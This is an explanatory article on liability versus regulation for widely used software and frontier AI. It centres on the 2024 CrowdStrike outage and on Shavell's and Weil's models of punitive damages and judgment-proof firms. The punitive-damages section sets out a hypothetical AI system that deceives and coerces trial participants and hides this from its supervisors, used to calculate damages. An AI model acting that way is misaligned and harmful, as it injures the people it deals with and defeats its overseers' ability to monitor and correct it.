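# Oversight of widely used software in proportion to societal risk, and the limits of liability

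## How one software fault can hit everyone at once

Oversight in proportion to societal risk is a proposal for governing very widely used software. Its supporters want makers to test and verify a program before release, under requirements that grow with the program's societal exposure. Societal exposure means how many people and essential services would suffer, and how badly, if the program failed everywhere at once. Most software is now released without any official check, and people harmed by a fault have to rely on contracts and lawsuits afterwards. The dispute over which arrangement works better covers ordinary products such as operating systems and antivirus tools, as well as frontier AI, the most capable AI models, where one trained model may serve many millions of people.

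The standard example is the outage of 19 July 2024, which was caused by a routine software update rather than an attack. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent the update to its customers, and it crashed millions of computers around the world.

### What the update did

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors laptops and servers for signs of intrusion. The company's customers tend to be large. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, said in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) that they included 298 of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) and 43 of the 50 US states.

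Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and which every other program depends on. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), security firms want their code in the kernel because there it can observe the whole machine, start before most malware does, and is hard for an intruder to switch off. But a failure in kernel code stops the whole machine, whereas Windows closes an ordinary application that fails and keeps running.

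CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new program code first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent new detection rules separately, in small data files, 10 to 12 times a day so that customers could recognise the latest attacks. It did not regard these files as code and did not release them in steps.

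The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new category of rule to the program. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because every test used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the 21st field, so the program never had to read that field. The first four sets of rules released that spring used the same wildcard and worked as intended.

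At 04:09 UTC on 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which put a real condition in the 21st field. An automatic checker had compared the file with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, no safeguard caught the error, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected machines that had not yet received the file but did little for those that had. Falcon loads early in startup, so a machine with the bad file on its disk could read it and crash again when it restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes computers stuck in such loops. Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage* sets out the remedy, which was to start each computer in a stripped-down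 repair mode, delete the file and restart. At first somebody had to do this by hand at every machine, which Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) stress in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* when explaining why some organisations were down for days. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online a week later.

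### Why it reached 8.5 million computers

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. These devices ran a recent version of Falcon and were online during the 78 minutes. Meyers confirmed at a congressional hearing that CrowdStrike had sent the file to all customers in one session (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Even customers who had chosen to run older versions of the code could not delay updates to the rules.

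The obvious alternative was a staged rollout, in which a company releases an update to a small share of users first and widens the release only if nothing breaks. Had the first stage covered one per cent of the affected machines, the same bug would have stopped about 85,000 computers, provided someone noticed before the next stage. CrowdStrike itself used staged rollouts for code, and Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that another security firm, Symantec, had adopted them after a faulty update crashed its customers' computers in 2007. CrowdStrike may also have had its own warning in April 2024, when one of its updates reportedly brought down a fleet of Linux servers. If so, that was a near miss, a failure with limited harm that could plausibly have been a catastrophe. The account rests on one engineer's comment in an online forum, which Gergely passes on.

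Still, CrowdStrike had a reason to send rules to everybody at once. Attackers move quickly, and customers lack a new rule's protection until they receive it. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, makes the same point about delay in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). Sending rules this way brought a small, certain benefit every day but risked a disaster that, by Meyers's account, CrowdStrike's processes had avoided for a decade.

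### What stopped, and what it cost

The affected computers, one per cent of Windows machines, belonged disproportionately to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights, by Guy Carpenter's count. Delta alone cancelled around 5,000 in three days, about a third of its schedule, according to Gergely. Gergely also lists an emergency number in Alaska that stopped working, a British news channel that could not broadcast, and restaurants in Japan that closed because their tills failed.

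Researchers have measured the effects on hospitals more closely than those on any other sector. Tully and colleagues had been scanning the internet-facing systems of American hospitals to detect ransomware attacks, and on 19 July they recorded disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that failed, they judged that 239 were directly related to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. They did not measure harm to patients. In Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, a CrowdStrike spokesperson called the work junk science, saying the team had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or Falcon and had ignored a separate failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), a report by Parametrix, a firm that monitors and insures cloud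 services, records the Azure failure on 18 July, so the 759 may include hospitals whose disruptions had another cause. The CrowdStrike outage certainly affected hospitals, since the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* described delayed, diverted and cancelled procedures on the day itself.

The most quoted estimate of the financial damage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It covers direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Health care companies lost $1.94 billion and banks $1.15 billion. Six airlines lost about $143 million each, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million in total. Parametrix did not count knock-on losses outside the Fortune 500, so the full total should be higher. The legal scholar Micah Musser uses a round $10 billion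 in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025). But Guy Carpenter also lists an estimate of $1 billion to $3 billion in economic losses from the modelling firm Guidewire Cyence, which is hard to reconcile with $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone. These modelling firms published within about two weeks of the outage, before most claims had come in. Their estimates support a total in the billions, but little more precision than that.

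Insurance covered a small part of the loss. Parametrix expected policies to pay 10 to 20 per cent of the Fortune 500's loss, and Guy Carpenter put the insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion. Large companies keep much of this risk themselves, and many policies pay only for interruptions longer than a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. Artemis' *CyberCube estimates insured losses from CrowdStrike event at $400m to $1.5bn* reports that CyberCube, a modelling firm, rated the outage as something the industry should expect every two to six years, though the hearing's chairman described it as the largest IT outage in history. In a statement carried by Insurance Journal (2024), CyberCube added that the outage fell far short of the catastrophes for which leading insurers hold capital.

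### Correlated, cascading and concentrated risk

*The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) describes three features that make software failures difficult for the law to handle, with CrowdStrike as the main example.

Musser calls the risk correlated because every customer runs an identical copy of the code. He grants that mass-produced goods share design defects too, but a defective car usually injures people one at a time, over years. A bad update can harm all its users in the same hour, and so can a hacker who finds a flaw in every copy. Two hypothetical cases show how this difference affects a maker's finances.

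| | Defect in a car | Fault in shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance of harm in a year | 1 in 10,000 for each car, independently | 1 in 1,000 for all machines together |
| Loss to each user harmed | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Usual year | about $10 million | nothing |
| Very bad year | $15 million | $10 billion |

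On average, the two products are equally harmful. The carmaker faces about a hundred injuries every year, can budget for them, and learns from each claim where the defect lies. Independent accidents average out, so its costs would exceed $15 million less than once in 100,000 years. The software maker's losses are concentrated in one year out of a thousand, when it owes a thousand times the carmaker's usual bill. In the other 999 years it pays nothing and has no claims to learn from.

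Software risk also cascades from customers to people who never dealt with the maker. Musser observes that CrowdStrike might have foreseen that a bad update would ground aircraft, but could hardly have foreseen what each grounded passenger would lose. American courts have long been wary of imposing liability for such indirect harm. Musser cites *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.*, in which a tenant who fell on the stairs during a New York blackout sued the electricity company. The state's highest court dismissed the claim because the company's contract was with the landlord and the court wanted to keep liability within a controllable range. Claims for purely financial harm face a stricter standard, since American law imposes no general duty to avoid accidentally causing such harm to strangers.

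Finally, a few suppliers serve most of the market. Four companies hold more than half of the market for the kind of protection CrowdStrike sells, and CrowdStrike has about a fifth. One supplier's mistake therefore reaches a large part of the economy. This concentration also makes the supplier hard to punish. If damages bankrupted CrowdStrike, its customers would lose one of the few firms able to defend them. Musser offers all this as a warning to people who want to expand liability. He is not arguing for a regulator, although people who want one can start from the same three facts.

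### Paying afterwards and checking beforehand

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. After the outage, CrowdStrike offered customers about $60 million in credits, according to a CNN report quoted in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is about one per cent of Parametrix's estimate of losses for the Fortune 500. CrowdStrike also lost business and faced lawsuits, but the gap between its costs and those losses is wide.

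Ex-post liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is one way to close it. Under a negligence rule, a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was. Musser reports that commentators largely agree CrowdStrike cut corners. But Meyers told the House hearing that he did not believe it was an industry standard to treat rule files as code, which could form part of a defence. A court would have to resolve that disagreement under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

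A court that finds a firm liable can award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, and sometimes punitive damages, an additional amount meant to punish or deter. Both depend on the defendant having enough money to pay. If the software maker in the table owned $2 billion, it could pay only a fifth of the $10 billion it owes, and nothing would be left to collect for punitive damages. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court would award.

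Ex-ante regulation sets requirements that a firm must meet before harm occurs, whether or not it ever does. For example, a rule could require security companies to release every update in stages. Such a rule does not depend on the firm's wealth, but it would burden careful and careless firms alike every day, and in CrowdStrike's trade it would also slow protection against real attackers.

The software maker in the table has a 97 per cent chance of going thirty years without the disaster. Its managers would see savings every quarter from skipping a test, and most would retire before the disaster happened, if it ever did. Which controls would make a firm take enough care to prevent a failure it may never experience?

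## The case for liability as the main safeguard

Supporters of liability would make a firm pay for the harm it causes and let it decide how to prevent that harm. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to spend $1 million on testing whenever this would reduce expected damages by more than $1 million. In principle, the same reasoning applies to a disaster that may never happen, provided the firm could pay for the damage. Much of the recent debate is about what to do when a firm could not pay.

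Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, applies this argument to frontier AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He wants tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, to be the main way of controlling AI risk, with regulation filling the gaps. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had proposed relying mainly on regulation and using tort law to fill the gaps.

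### What the firm knows

Weil's main reason for favouring liability is that developers understand their systems better than officials do. To write a good safety rule, an agency has to estimate how large a risk is, how much the rule would reduce it and what compliance would cost, and then keep the rule up to date. Weil expects even capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax. A tax on risk would face a similar problem, because two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A court applying strict liability has to establish that a system caused the harm, but it can leave the choice of precautions to the developer.

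Rules also tend to require precautions that are already known. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to keep searching for new precautions and to delay a release when the existing ones are too weak. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gives the example of a lab that waits six months for better tools to inspect its model's inner workings.

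Weil argues that negligence law would not have this effect, because a developer that had taken every established precaution would probably win its case, even if it knew those precautions might fail. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares this with a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. He thinks existing product liability law adds little, since a claim about a faulty design usually depends on showing that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. He wants courts to treat the training and release of some AI models as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which American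 law imposes strict liability for any harm caused.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. AI may benefit many people who never pay its developer, and a developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit might abandon a project that society would want. Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. This is a better solution in theory, but it requires officials to judge which AI projects deserve money, and Weil argues against detailed rules on the grounds that officials understand AI poorly.

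### What enforcement costs

Liability may also be cheaper to enforce than regulation, even under a negligence rule. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observes that a court examines a firm's precautions only after harm has occurred, whereas an inspector has to examine them whether or not harm occurs.

Suppose a sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts a restaurant's risk of fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. If the owner is liable for that harm, sprinklers cut the expected damages from $4,000 to $1,000, so it makes sense to install them. Suppose also that checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. An inspector who visits every restaurant spends $500 on each, while a court checks only the 1 per cent that have a fire, at an average cost of $5 per restaurant.

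The gap shrinks if the inspector visits only a random sample of restaurants. With a fine of $100,000, a 2 per cent chance of inspection is enough to make the sprinklers worth buying, and inspections cost an average of $10 per restaurant. Shavell proves that negligence remains cheaper in his model as long as the maximum penalty is the same and firms can pay it. Sprinklers reduce fires and therefore lawsuits, but they don't reduce the number of inspections needed.

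Liability saves the most compared with regulation when there are many firms and harm is rare. Widely used software has few suppliers, and one check on a product can protect all its users, so regulating it would be less wasteful than regulating restaurants. But CrowdStrike sent out new rule files 10 to 12 times a day, and having officials examine each one would have been slow and expensive.

Shavell adds that because courts look at fewer cases, they can examine each one more closely. A fire code might not mention paper decorations near a halogen lamp, but a court would consider them if they had caught fire. Likewise, few rule-writers would have thought to forbid CrowdStrike from using a wildcard for the 21st field in all its tests. Shavell therefore thinks a firm should still be open to negligence claims after it has complied with every regulation. He recommends using both liability and regulation,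 because the threat of a lawsuit is weaker when victims cannot prove who harmed them or when the firm lacks the assets to pay.

### Harms that nobody pays for

Firms often escape paying for harm they have caused. Victims may never learn which program exposed their data, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, propose raising damages in the cases that succeed to make up for the harm that goes unpaid. If a firm causes a loss of h and has a probability q of having to pay for it, the court should set total damages at h/q. The firm then expects to pay q × h/q = h, the full loss. For example, a firm that pays for only one harm in four should pay four times the loss each time.

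On this view, punitive damages should depend little on how badly the firm behaved. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award them even without egregious conduct if the defendant has escaped liability before. By the same logic, a careless firm whose responsibility is obvious should usually pay only for the loss. CrowdStrike's responsibility for the July 2024 outage was clear the same day, so the rule would justify punitive damages only to the extent that victims with good claims did not sue.

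It is doubtful that punitive damages deter much in practice. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, compares accident rates and other measures of risk in American states with and without punitive damages and finds no significant deterrent effect. This does not test Polinsky and Shavell's rule, because courts in those states were not multiplying damages by 1/q, but it is a reason for caution about how firms would respond. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish the right people inside a corporation, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees at fault.

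### Paying for a near miss

The 1/q rule does not help when the unpaid harm is a single enormous loss. A court cannot collect extra damages from a firm that the catastrophe has bankrupted, and a bad enough catastrophe might stop the courts from working. Weil calls such a loss an uninsurable risk, meaning a possible loss too large for private insurers to cover.

Weil would collect the money earlier, from near misses. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for that harm and also for the catastrophe it risked, in proportion to how likely the catastrophe was. He contrasts this with the position that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took during the debate over a California bill on frontier AI. It told lawmakers that it would rather see companies held responsible for actual catastrophes than subject to enforcement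 beforehand. Weil objects that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a firm facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the damage doubles.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

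0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Dividing the $2 billion in punitive damages among the 100 participants gives each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000. A large company could pay the $2.01 billion total, but no company could pay $1 trillion. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

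The idea suits ordinary software too. The hypothetical software maker from the previous section owns $2 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. It could not pay $8 billion of that loss, a shortfall that averages $8 million a year. If the same weakness also causes a small failure about once every ten years, punitive damages of $80 million for each one would charge the firm for that shortfall. Managers who expect to retire before the disaster could easily still be in charge when the firm has to pay those damages.

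### How large the award must be

In the clinical trial example, $2 billion is the right amount only if every release as risky as this one leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the award should be ten times as large, which is $20 billion in total or $200 million for each participant.

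Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula that can produce this larger figure:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own loss of $100,000. CT is the total compensable harm that the defendant's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk. This example assumes for simplicity that EP and EA are equal, so the last term drops out.

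If the near miss was certain to happen, CT is $10 million and S is $20 million. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, CT is $1 million and S rises to $200 million, the award needed for full deterrence. But when Weil explains how a jury would find CT, he has the jury estimate how much compensable harm the system has actually done. After a near miss that is $10 million, however unlikely the near miss was, so the award falls back to $20 million. In the one in ten case, the expected award would not cover nine-tenths of the risk.

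The choice between the definition and the shortcut would also affect how developers behave. Under the definition, a developer that made near misses rarer but left the catastrophe just as likely would not reduce its expected punitive damages, because each award would grow in proportion. Under the shortcut, it could halve its expected punitive damages by halving its visible failures. Weil told AXRP that he worries about developers preventing the small harms without reducing the large risk. The term EP/EA is meant to discourage this by attaching the largest awards to injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Even so, a developer that eliminated every small failure would pay nothing, because it would face no plaintiffs.

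Larger awards are also harder to collect. Weil understands that insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. If a court could collect no more than that, the example would work out as follows.

| Chance that a risky release leads to a near miss | Punitive award needed | For each of 100 plaintiffs | Share a court could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2 billion | $20 million | All |
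| 1 in 2 | $4 billion | $40 million | All |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion | $200 million | Half |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $2 billion | 5 per cent |

On these figures, the scheme deters fully only if at least one risky release in five leads to a near miss. A developer with large assets could pay more than an insurer would cover, so the scheme could work even if near misses were rarer. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, the limit falls to ten times that loss. He points out that courts might never have to make such an award, since the expectation of paying is enough to change developers' behavior. That expectation still depends on how often near misses would precede an AI catastrophe, which nobody has been able to measure.

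A jury would also have to estimate N. Weil concedes that this is difficult but says that regulators need a similar estimate, at least implicitly, and have to make it before they have seen the system fail. Under his own formula, juries lose part of this advantage. In a passage he quotes from his full paper, he says that experts can use the failure to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, but should not change their estimate of how probable those routes were, because the developer did not know about the failure when it released the system. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.02 per cent, the award in his example is either $2 billion or $200 million. Weil thinks that juries can be inaccurate as long as their errors do not consistently go in one direction. But if a jury guesses far too high, the award may be too large to collect, and it would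 then not make up for another jury's guessing far too low.

### What courts would have to change

American courts today would probably refuse the awards in Weil's example. They grant punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil expects plaintiffs to have trouble proving even ordinary carelessness in most AI cases.

The Supreme Court also limits the size of punitive awards under the Constitution's due process guarantee. Klass's *Punitive Damages and Valuing Harm* explains that in 2003 the Court created a presumption that punitive damages may be at most a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages. Weil's awards are 200 times the compensatory damages, or 2,000 times if only one risky release in ten leads to a near miss. A multiple of nine would allow $900,000 per participant and $90 million in total, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion. The presumption has exceptions for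 cases where the compensatory damages are small or the harm is hard to value. Neither fits well, because $10 million is a substantial sum and the harm that is hard to value is a catastrophe that did not happen.

The Supreme Court went further in maritime cases. *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* limited punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages, based on the median ratio between the two in samples of past verdicts. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* argues that this limit lacks a sound scientific basis. Past verdicts do not show what ratio would deter a rare catastrophe, but lower courts must still follow the Supreme Court's ruling.

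Weil does not expect judges to adopt his proposal on punitive damages. He notes that they did not adopt the one by Polinsky and Shavell, who are far more prominent than he is. A state legislature could abolish the malice requirement, and a statute that warned developers in advance might also meet some of the constitutional objections. He also wants legislators to require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. However, he told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes AI will be an exception, since making developers pay for harm is a milder step than banning or pausing their work. He has continued to promote the combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages, and Harvard College (2026) listed a talk by him on it that February.

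### Harms beyond the reach of a lawsuit

Some harms would escape liability even if courts and legislatures did everything Weil asks. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, says that AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections would be unlikely to give anyone grounds to sue. Other harms have causes too remote for a court to trace. A lab might publish details of its model that help competitors catch up, and the leading lab might respond by rushing out its next system. If that system then hurt someone, the victim could not realistically sue the lab that published the details.

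Liability is also harder to enforce against foreign developers. People they harm could sue in their own country's courts, but may be unable to collect if the developer has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Governments are even harder to deter, because the law often shields them from lawsuits and their officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

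Weil's most important concession is that policymakers may need to consider approval regulation for uninsurable risks if near misses turn out to be unlikely. Under approval regulation, a regulator must accept test evidence before a product may go to market. Weil sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be unlikely. He and supporters of approval regulation therefore disagree partly about whether dangerous AI systems would usually cause small harms before large ones.

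### Where the law is widening

The European Union has extended liability for software, though by less than Weil proposes. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and does not require a person harmed by a defect to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can usually avoid liability, however, by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence weakens the incentive to look for unknown dangers, and Weil sees that incentive as the main advantage of strict liability.

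Only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for purely financial losses. If the directive had applied in July 2024, a patient injured because a faulty update stopped a hospital's equipment might have had a claim. Delta and the other companies whose losses make up Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate would have had no claim under the directive, and neither would a stranded passenger who lost only money.

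## Why damages cannot deter losses larger than the firm

A broader law could give Delta and its stranded passengers a claim, but no law can make a firm pay more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, leaving the victims to bear the other $70,000, and so will be only as careful as if the harm were $30,000.

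The same limit applies to companies when a failure is large enough. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) works out how much care such a firm would take and when a safety standard would work better than liability. The model appeared in a journal in 1984, and much of the later argument about liability and regulation starts from it.

### What society should spend and what the firm will spend

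Let x be the money a firm spends on care and p(x) the chance of an accident. The chance falls as x rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident would do harm h, the total cost to society is

x + p(x) × h.

The best level of care minimizes the sum of spending on care and expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by one dollar.

The firm has a different sum to minimise. Let y be its assets, and q the chance that it has to pay after causing harm. Its expected cost is

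x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) means the smaller of h and y. The two sums match only if the firm is certain to face a claim and can pay it in full. Otherwise the firm takes too little care. Its care rises with the possible harm until h reaches y, and then stops rising. A firm with $4 billion would be equally careful with a product that could do $4 billion of harm and one that could do $400 billion.

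An invented software company can illustrate the size of the gap. Suppose that its product has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing everywhere at once, and that spending x million dollars a year on testing reduces this to

p(x) = 0.01 × e^(−x/10).

Suppose a company that owns $4 billion is deciding how much to spend on testing software whose failure would do $100 billion of harm, and victims are certain to sue. Without testing, the chance of failure is 1 per cent, and each $10 million spent on testing removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. The sum of testing costs and expected losses is lowest when spending is 10 × ln(0.001 × L) million dollars, where L is the loss, in millions of dollars, that the decision-maker takes into account. For society, L is 100,000, so testing should receive about $46 million. The company can lose only the $4 billion it owns, so its L is 4,000 and it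 would spend about $14 million.

| Per year | Best for society | Best for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on testing | $46.1 million | $13.9 million |
| Chance of failure | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $250 million |
| Total cost to society | $56.1 million | $263.9 million |
| Company's own expected cost | $46.5 million | $23.9 million |

The company saves $32 million on testing and makes the disaster 25 times more likely. If its managers did what was best for society, the company would be about $23 million a year worse off, and a competitor might not make the same choice.

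Punitive damages do not help here. If a court multiplied the damages by ten, the company would owe $1 trillion instead of $100 billion but would still lose only $4 billion. Its best choice would therefore remain $13.9 million.

Higher damages do help with a smaller loss that often goes unpaid. Suppose a failure would cost $2 billion and the company would have to pay only half the time. Spending about $7 million on testing would be best for society, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion per failure and has no reason to spend anything. If the court doubles the damages to $4 billion, which is all the company owns, the company expects to pay $2 billion and spends the right amount. This is Polinsky and Shavell's rule of dividing the loss by q. The most the company can expect to pay for a failure is q × y, so higher damages can restore the right level of care only when h is no larger than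 that. With q at one half, the company would expect to pay at most $2 billion for a $3 billion loss, even though it owns enough to cover the whole loss. Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to avoid this limit by charging the firm while it can still pay.

A firm that cannot pay for a disaster may also launch products it should not. In the example, the company profits from any product that earns it more than $23.9 million a year before these costs, even though the product costs society $263.9 million. Shavell's own example is an electricity company that has only $100 million to lose and so builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. He adds that safety regulation only partly solves this problem, because a firm that obeys the rules still does not pay for the remaining risk.

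### When a required standard does better

Shavell compares liability with a regulator that can demand care. Each firm in the model knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for all firms, and the best one is the level of care that would suit a firm that could do average harm. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

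Regulation works better than liability if firms have few enough assets, if victims are unlikely enough to sue, or if firms are so alike that one standard suits most of them. Otherwise liability works better, because each firm acts on what it knows about itself. Combining them works better than either alone when liability is weaker than ideal but still strong enough to influence some firms. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Adding liability achieves nothing if it is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, and a standard is unnecessary if every firm could pay and every victim would sue.

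In Shavell's numerical example, the chance of an accident is e^(−0.1x), where x is the dollars a firm spends on care, and the possible harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. The best single standard is $86.12 of care, which is the right amount for a firm that could do $55,000 of harm. The table shows the average cost to society per firm, including both care and expected harm, for Shavell's three combinations of assets and chance of suit, calculated from the model's formulas. If every firm took ideal care, this average would be $94.62.

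| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | $86.12 standard alone | Best standard alongside liability | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $70 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $76 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $86.12 | $96.13 |

Shavell concludes that liability does better in the $70,000 case, although by these formulas the two are nearly tied and the standard is a few cents cheaper. The other two results are clear. With assets of $80,000, the $70 standard affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and the rest take more care than it requires. With assets of $60,000, every firm takes exactly the care the regulator requires.

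The differences are small because even the poorest firms in this example could pay for 60 per cent of the worst accident, whereas the software company could pay for 4 per cent. A regulator could therefore make large mistakes and still improve on liability. If it required half the right spending, $23 million, the total cost to society would be $123 million. If it required twice the right spending, the total would be $92 million. Both are far below the $264 million under liability. But this assumes that the required spending reduces the risk as much as spending the company would have chosen. A regulator that made companies spend $46 million on useless paperwork would only add to the cost.

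Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that should decide between the two methods:

- whether the firms or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether firms could pay for the harm
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- what each method costs to administer

Liability works well when someone fells a tree onto a neighbour's garage, because no official knows about that particular tree and its owner can probably pay for the damage. The case for regulation is stronger for dams, explosives and nuclear plants, where the harm may exceed the assets of whoever causes it. Shavell believes the law roughly follows this pattern, but grants that interest groups have also shaped it.

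Widely used software has features of both groups. Its makers know their code better than any official does, and courts need to act only when something goes wrong. However, each new customer adds to the loss a single fault could cause, and usually adds much less to the maker's revenue, since few customers would pay a yearly fee close to the cost of a serious outage. As a product spreads, its maker therefore becomes less able to pay for the losses when the product fails.

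Shavell's result depends on courts that measure harm correctly. When courts make mistakes, using both regulation and lawsuits is not always best. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model courts and regulators that both misjudge whether a precaution is worthwhile. They find that regulation should sometimes replace lawsuits altogether, if the activity is worth more to society than the harm that careless firms might do. When lawsuits remain possible, a firm that obeys every rule may still give up a useful product for fear of a mistaken verdict.

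### Losses that never reach a court

Legislators cannot make a firm pay more than it owns, but they can change the chance that it has to pay damages. That chance is low for ordinary software in the United States.

The main obstacle for victims is the economic loss rule, under which American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial harm. Musser concludes that this gives most software makers near immunity, because their products can rarely cause any other kind of harm. Courts have let claims proceed where faulty software burned a patient's heart or stalled a truck at a junction, but a company that closes for a week because its computers crashed has a weaker claim.

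Judges defend the rule because they worry that a moment's carelessness could otherwise lead to unlimited claims from strangers, and because they expect a contract between supplier and customer to settle who bears the loss. But software suppliers usually write contracts that exclude or limit their liability, customers can seldom negotiate, and courts routinely enforce the terms. If contracts limited the invented company's total liability to $1 billion, it would have no financial reason to spend anything on testing, and the yearly chance of failure would be 1 per cent. The law varies between states. After a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court examined the economic loss rule in eleven states and found that in six it did not bar the claims at that early stage of the case.

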